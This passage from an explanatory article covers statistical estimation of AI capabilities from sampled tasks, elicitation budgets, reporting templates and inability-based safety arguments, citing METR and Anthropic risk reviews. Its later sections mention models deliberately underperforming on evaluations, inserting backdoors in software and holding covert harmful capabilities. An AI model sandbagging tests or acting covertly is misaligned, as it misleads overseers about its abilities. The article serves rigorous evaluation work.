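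Of the 337 tasks, the model has solved 80 and probably failed another 10 through bad luck. Nobody has tried the other 247, so nearly three-quarters of the estimate depends on the tried tasks being typical of their groups.

It also depends heavily on eight solved tasks in group B. The 95% margin of error for that group is

600 × 1.96 × √(0.20 × 0.80 / 40) / 0.89 = about 84 tasks either way

The margin for group A is only about 35. Independent errors combine as the square root of the sum of their squares, so the margin for the total is about 90, which gives a range of roughly 250 to 430. One more solved task in group B would have raised the estimate by 17, and one more in group A would have raised it by 3.

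The 0.89 is itself an estimate, but allowing for that adds only about two tasks to the margin. Whether 0.89 applies to both groups matters more, and eight solved tasks are too few to tell. If five attempts reveal only 60% of the group B tasks that the model can do, it can do 200 tasks in that group instead of 135, and about 400 in total.

### Why the elicitation gap can't simply be added

All these figures apply to the budget the evaluator used, say 10 million tokens per attempt. To see how much more the model could do with 100 million, she reruns 15 randomly chosen failures from each group, with five new attempts at each. The model solves three of the 15 in each group, or 20%.

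Before any correction, her results imply that the model would solve 300 of the 1,000 tasks and fail 700. If the larger budget turns 20% of those failures into successes, it adds 140 tasks. It is tempting to add the 37 from the correction for missed detections as well:

300 + 37 + 140 = 477

This counts some tasks twice. The 37 are tasks the model could do with the original budget but would fail five times in a row by chance. In five more attempts with a larger budget, it should solve at least 33 of them, provided the extra tokens don't make it less reliable. Most of the 37 are therefore already among the 140, and a better estimate is 300 + 140 = 440, or slightly more because the reruns will miss some tasks too. The elicitation gap is about 103 tasks.

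The two corrections can be added together only if the larger budget helps with none of the tasks the model missed by chance. The simplest way to avoid double counting is to treat each budget as a separate level of effort, with its own estimate.

Thirty reruns don't measure the gap precisely. The true share of failures that the larger budget would recover could plausibly be anywhere from 7% to about 40%, so the evaluator should present the gap as a range of scenarios. The first column here covers only tasks beyond the model's ability at the original budget, which avoids the double counting:

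| Share of the other 663 tasks that the larger budget brings within reach | Tasks added | Total |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 337 |
| 5% | 33 | 370 |
| 15% | 99 | 436 |
| 40% | 265 | 602 |

The reruns fit the 15% scenario best. A gap of about 6% affects the estimate more than the correction for missed detections does. At 14% the gap exceeds the margin of error, and at 17% it exceeds the 113-task difference between the estimates with and without the groups. Above 17%, the evaluator's effort affects the estimate more than any of these statistical factors.

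Gaps of this size are realistic. In the UK AI Security Institute's tests on Humanity's Last Exam, a larger token budget turned about 17% of failures into successes, though part of the gain was better reliability on questions the models could already answer.

Testing more tasks reduces the margin of error but not the gap between what a model scored and what it could do. If an evaluator has money left after a first round of tests and suspects that this gap is large, she should spend some of the money trying harder to get the model to succeed at a few tasks it failed before she adds hundreds of tasks at the original budget per task.

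### More tasks or more attempts

With enough money for another 300 attempts in group B, the evaluator could try 150 tasks twice, 30 tasks ten times, or something in between. MacKenzie and Royle compare such designs by the variance of the estimated share, which for s tasks with K attempts each is approximately

(ψ / s) × [1 − ψ + (1 − P) / (P − Kp(1 − p)^(K − 1))]

Here P is the chance of at least one success in K attempts at a task the model can do. The 1 − ψ term reflects luck in which tasks she draws, and the fraction after it reflects the difficulty of telling missed tasks from impossible ones. Adding attempts per task shrinks only the fraction, while adding tasks shrinks the whole expression.

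The table applies the formula to 300 attempts with p at 0.36. The last two columns give the 95% margin of error in percentage points:

| Attempts per task | Tasks | If the model can do 22% | If the model can do 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 150 | 15.1 | 26.2 |
| 3 | 100 | 12.0 | 18.3 |
| 4 | 75 | 11.5 | 15.3 |
| 5 | 60 | 11.7 | 14.0 |
| 6 | 50 | 12.3 | 13.5 |
| 10 | 30 | 15.1 | 14.8 |

Four attempts per task are best when the model can do few of the tasks, and six when it can do most of them. In the second case, most failures are misses, meaning failures on tasks the model can do, so it is worth finding out how often misses happen. MacKenzie and Royle similarly advise surveying more sites less intensively for a rare species and fewer sites more intensively for a common one. They recommend at least three visits to each site even when a single visit finds the species more than half the time.

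Preparing a task also costs money. If writing the instructions and finding a grader for one group B task costs as much as ten attempts, the best number of attempts per task in the 22% case rises from four to six, because repeating a task is then much cheaper than adding a new one.

How the evaluator divides tasks between groups can affect the margin of error more than the number of attempts does. If she had split her original 200 tasks into 91 from group A and 109 from group B, the margin of error on the total would have been about 68 tasks instead of 90, with no extra attempts. Expert graders would have made that split more expensive, but 40 tasks were too few for a group that makes up 60% of the list.

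She could save attempts by stopping work on a task as soon as the model solves it, which ecologists call a removal design. With a maximum of five attempts per task, this would cut the number of attempts needed by about a quarter in group A and a tenth in group B. MacKenzie and Royle found that the best removal design is generally the most efficient of those they studied, but they suggest that it may be less robust when the assumptions are wrong. It would also leave her with only one success per solved task, so she could no longer use repeated successes to see whether p varies between tasks, and a false success would be harder to notice.

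How an evaluator schedules attempts can also bias the estimate. MacKenzie and Royle point out that if the same observer always visits the same sites, differences between observers turn into differences between sites, which makes the estimated share too low. They suggest rotating observers, and an evaluator with five prompts should likewise use each prompt once on every task, instead of giving each prompt its own fifth of the tasks.

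Retesting only old successes causes another bias, because it can reveal losses but not gains. Ecologists sometimes survey only places where a species once lived, and then see a decline even if the species is stable overall. In the earlier example, the old model version could do 45% of tasks and the new one 55%, but the new one would succeed on only 98% of the tasks the old one could do. A tester who retested only those tasks would report a slight decline.

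### A random audit of untried tasks

The evaluator decides to use the 300 attempts on 60 tasks, drawn at random from the 560 in group B that nobody has tried. Before running them, she writes down a prediction that the model will solve about 12, based on the 20% success rate from the first round. Because both rounds are small samples, any result from 2 to 22 would be consistent with that rate.

The model solves 13. She combines the two rounds, which gives 21 solved out of 100 in group B. Her estimate for the whole list rises from 337 to 344, and the range narrows to about 280 to 410.

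If it had solved 27 instead, the result would have been outside the predicted range, and the most likely explanation would be that the first 40 tasks were not a random sample. Perhaps a colleague had picked the ones that looked hardest. She should then leave those 40 out, because they would bias the estimate, and use only the audit, which would put the total at about 505.

The audit also tests predictions for individual tasks. A standard measure is the Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted chance of success and the result, where a success counts as 1 and a failure as 0. Lower is better, and perfect predictions score 0. Here, a prediction of 20% for each of the 60 tasks would score 0.17.

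Suppose she had also fitted a regression on task features, which gave half of the tasks a 5% chance and the other half a 35% chance. If the model solved 2 of the first half and 11 of the second, the regression would score 0.15, which is better than the flat 20% estimate, so the features carried some information about which tasks the model could do. If the regression had scored worse, she would have had good reason to drop it, however well it fitted the first round.

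She must record both sets of predictions before the audit starts. Afterwards it is too easy to remember the regression that worked.

### What to put in the report

The table has one row for each thing a reader needs in order to interpret or challenge the estimate, and separate columns for the two budgets:

| | Original budget | Ten times the budget |
|---|---|---|
| List | 400 tasks graded by computer and 600 by experts | The same |
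| Standard | At least a one-in-ten chance of success per attempt | The same |
| Effort | Five attempts of 10 million tokens, standard agent software, no extra training | Five attempts of 100 million tokens, otherwise the same |
| Share untried at this effort | 74% | 97% |
| Estimate | About 345 of 1,000 | About 445 of 1,000 |
| 95% interval | 280 to 410 | Roughly 350 to 590 |
| Assumption that would change it most | Five attempts reveal group B abilities as often as group A abilities; if they reveal only 60%, the estimate is about 410 | Failures on untried tasks would respond to the larger budget as the 30 rerun failures did |

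The interval in the second column covers only the uncertainty in the reruns. The evaluator should state below the table how many tasks have been demonstrated, now 93, and when the tests were run.

The last row is probably the most useful, and the one published evaluations are most likely to omit. An interval covers only sampling error, but readers tend to assume that it covers other sources of error too. Here, one doubtful assumption about group B could move the estimate to the top of its interval. To find the assumption for this row, the evaluator changes each assumption in turn to the least favourable value she considers plausible, recalculates the estimate, and reports the assumption that moves it furthest.

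A common format would also let outsiders check claims. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that companies do not make "structured, standardized claims about risk and safety" that others can cleanly verify or falsify. She worries that people are discussing outside auditors before there is anything definite for them to audit. An auditor with access to the task list and the model could test in a few days a claim such as "about 345 of these 1,000 tasks at this budget."

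### When the claim is that a model is unable

A developer who argues that a model is safe because it can't do something dangerous needs the same rows, but the share of tasks is the wrong figure to report. If any one of 20 dangerous tasks is enough to cause a disaster, showing that the model can't do 19 of them doesn't show that it's safe.

Suppose the model has failed each of the 20 tasks five times, p is again 0.36, and the chance that it could do each one was 22% before testing. The updating formula reduces that chance to about 3% per task. If the tasks are independent, the chance that the model can do at least one of them is still about 45%. With 15 failures on each task, that chance falls below 1%.

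That result holds only for the budget used in the tests. If ten times the budget would make 15% of such tasks solvable, there is a 96% chance that at least one of the 20 would become solvable. The chance would be lower if the tasks were alike, since the model would then tend to solve all or none of them. The extra ten attempts per task would still have falsely reassured anyone worried about an attacker with more money.

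Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* describes what such an argument has to establish. It defines a capability evaluation as one that puts an upper bound on how badly a model could score on a measure of risk in a particular deployment. The evaluator first chooses the measure, such as the number of backdoors (hidden weaknesses) a model inserts in a company's software each month. She then builds a test task that resembles the dangerous work, draws out the model's best performance on it, and extrapolates to the real deployment.

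Barnett and Thiergart deny that evaluations can establish upper bounds in general, but Redwood Research's bound covers only a stated group of users and a fixed deployment. For malicious users, the bound holds only if the red team standing in for the attackers is at least as capable as they are, a condition much like the one Barnett and Thiergart set for misuse. For example, a hundred full-time contractors are probably more numerous and more capable than all the lone terrorists who might use the model.

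The comparison goes out of date as outsiders publish better prompts, agent software and training methods. A developer that keeps the model on secure servers can rerun the evaluation with these methods and respond if the results get worse. Once it releases the weights, it can't withdraw the model, and no red team can anticipate everything the research community might later invent. The effort row of an inability claim therefore needs a date, and someone must be responsible for retesting.

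Redwood Research also considers models that underperform without any user involved. The developer should list the ways this could happen, including deliberate underperformance, reluctance to do harmful tasks, and imitation of a human who would do worse, then argue that each is absent or that training would have removed it. A safety margin can allow for small errors, but Redwood Research notes that even a small shortfall may be unacceptable when success on any one of many tasks would be dangerous, as with the 20 tasks above.

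### How often a test would miss the danger

An inability argument also needs an estimate of how likely the tests were to find the ability if it existed. Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024), in *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities*, offer a simple model of this. They place every danger on a single scale, here from 0 to 10, and treat the highest level that the tests detect as a lower bound on the model's true level. The tests have a sensitivity r at each level, which measures how readily they detect that level of danger. If a model's true level has passed a threshold, then

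Chance of missing the crossing = e^(−area under r between the threshold and the true level)

If the threshold is 5, the model is at level 10 and the sensitivity is 0.5 throughout, the area under the sensitivity curve between those levels is 2.5, and the tests have an 8% chance of missing the crossing. If the sensitivity drops to 0.1 above level 6, perhaps because nobody has built harder tests, the area falls to 0.9 and the chance of a miss rises to 41%. With the same drop in sensitivity and a threshold of 8, where testing is thin, the chance of a miss is 82%.

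These chances determine how reassuring a clean result is. Suppose there was a 20% chance before testing that the model had passed the threshold:

| Chance that the tests miss a crossing | Chance that the model has crossed, after a clean result |
|---|---|
| 8% | 2% |
| 41% | 9% |
| 82% | 17% |

In the last row, the clean result has told the developer almost nothing.

The numbers are illustrative, and Bova and colleagues acknowledge that the sensitivity of real evaluations is hard to infer. Their model also assumes that dangers fall on one scale and that tests never raise false alarms. The model is still useful for deciding which tests to build. In their analysis, developers who test only near the current level of danger fall further behind as AI systems improve, while those who test only around a distant threshold don't see the trend towards it. They recommend dividing the budget between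 the two kinds of test.

Where a suitable reference model exists, a positive control would give better evidence of sensitivity than any assumed curve.

### Inability arguments in 2026

In June 2026, METR (2026) published a short summary of its tests of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 before release. Its conclusion is an inability claim, and the rows of the template show what supports it:

| | Claim about Mythos 5 |
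|---|---|
| List | 38 of METR's hardest software tasks, plus a more open-ended research task |
| Standard | Able to "fully and reliably" automate research and development for frontier projects lasting several weeks |
| Effort | Access through Anthropic's interface, with no budget or number of attempts given |
| Share untried | Not given for projects of that length |
| Estimate | "Likely unable" |
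| Interval | None, because the tasks were not hard enough to set an upper limit |
| Assumption that would change it most | Probably that Mythos 5 was a roughly normal step up from earlier models |

METR was open about most of this. It called the evaluation preliminary and wrote that a more confident judgement would need more time, tests and information from the developer. The 38 tasks were meant to provide a quick upper limit, but Mythos 5 solved some that no public model METR had evaluated had solved. METR saw the model misread subtle instructions and focus on the wrong measures of success in research. These are signs of weakness, but they don't show how often it would fail on a project lasting weeks. The conclusion therefore relies largely on the trend in earlier models and a little extra evidence from Anthropic.

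Anthropic made a broader argument in August, when it raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models from very low to low, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. In that part of its *Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic first claims that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities (abilities to act harmfully without being noticed). The first limitation it lists is that these capabilities may be stronger than it believes.

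METR's reviewers agreed with the rating but not with all of the reasoning. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes judged that the risk was probably low mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, rather than because of safeguards or alignment training. They also questioned the report's methodology, as Mowshowitz notes in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (2026).

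The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and described their review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but redacted nothing, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions during the publication process. Their agreement is evidence that informed outsiders found the inability argument plausible, but it doesn't add a new measurement of what the models can do.

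A safety argument that rests mainly on a model's limited capabilities weakens with each more capable model, even if safeguards and training stay just as good. For research automation, the argument may already have been close to no longer holding. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), a separate assessment made with much greater access to Anthropic's data, agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low. But it found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

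*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) reported that these capabilities were also getting harder to measure. Developers who argue that a model is safe because it lacks a capability should therefore decide in advance which result would invalidate that argument, such as a first confirmed success on a project lasting several weeks, and have other safeguards ready by the time it occurs.
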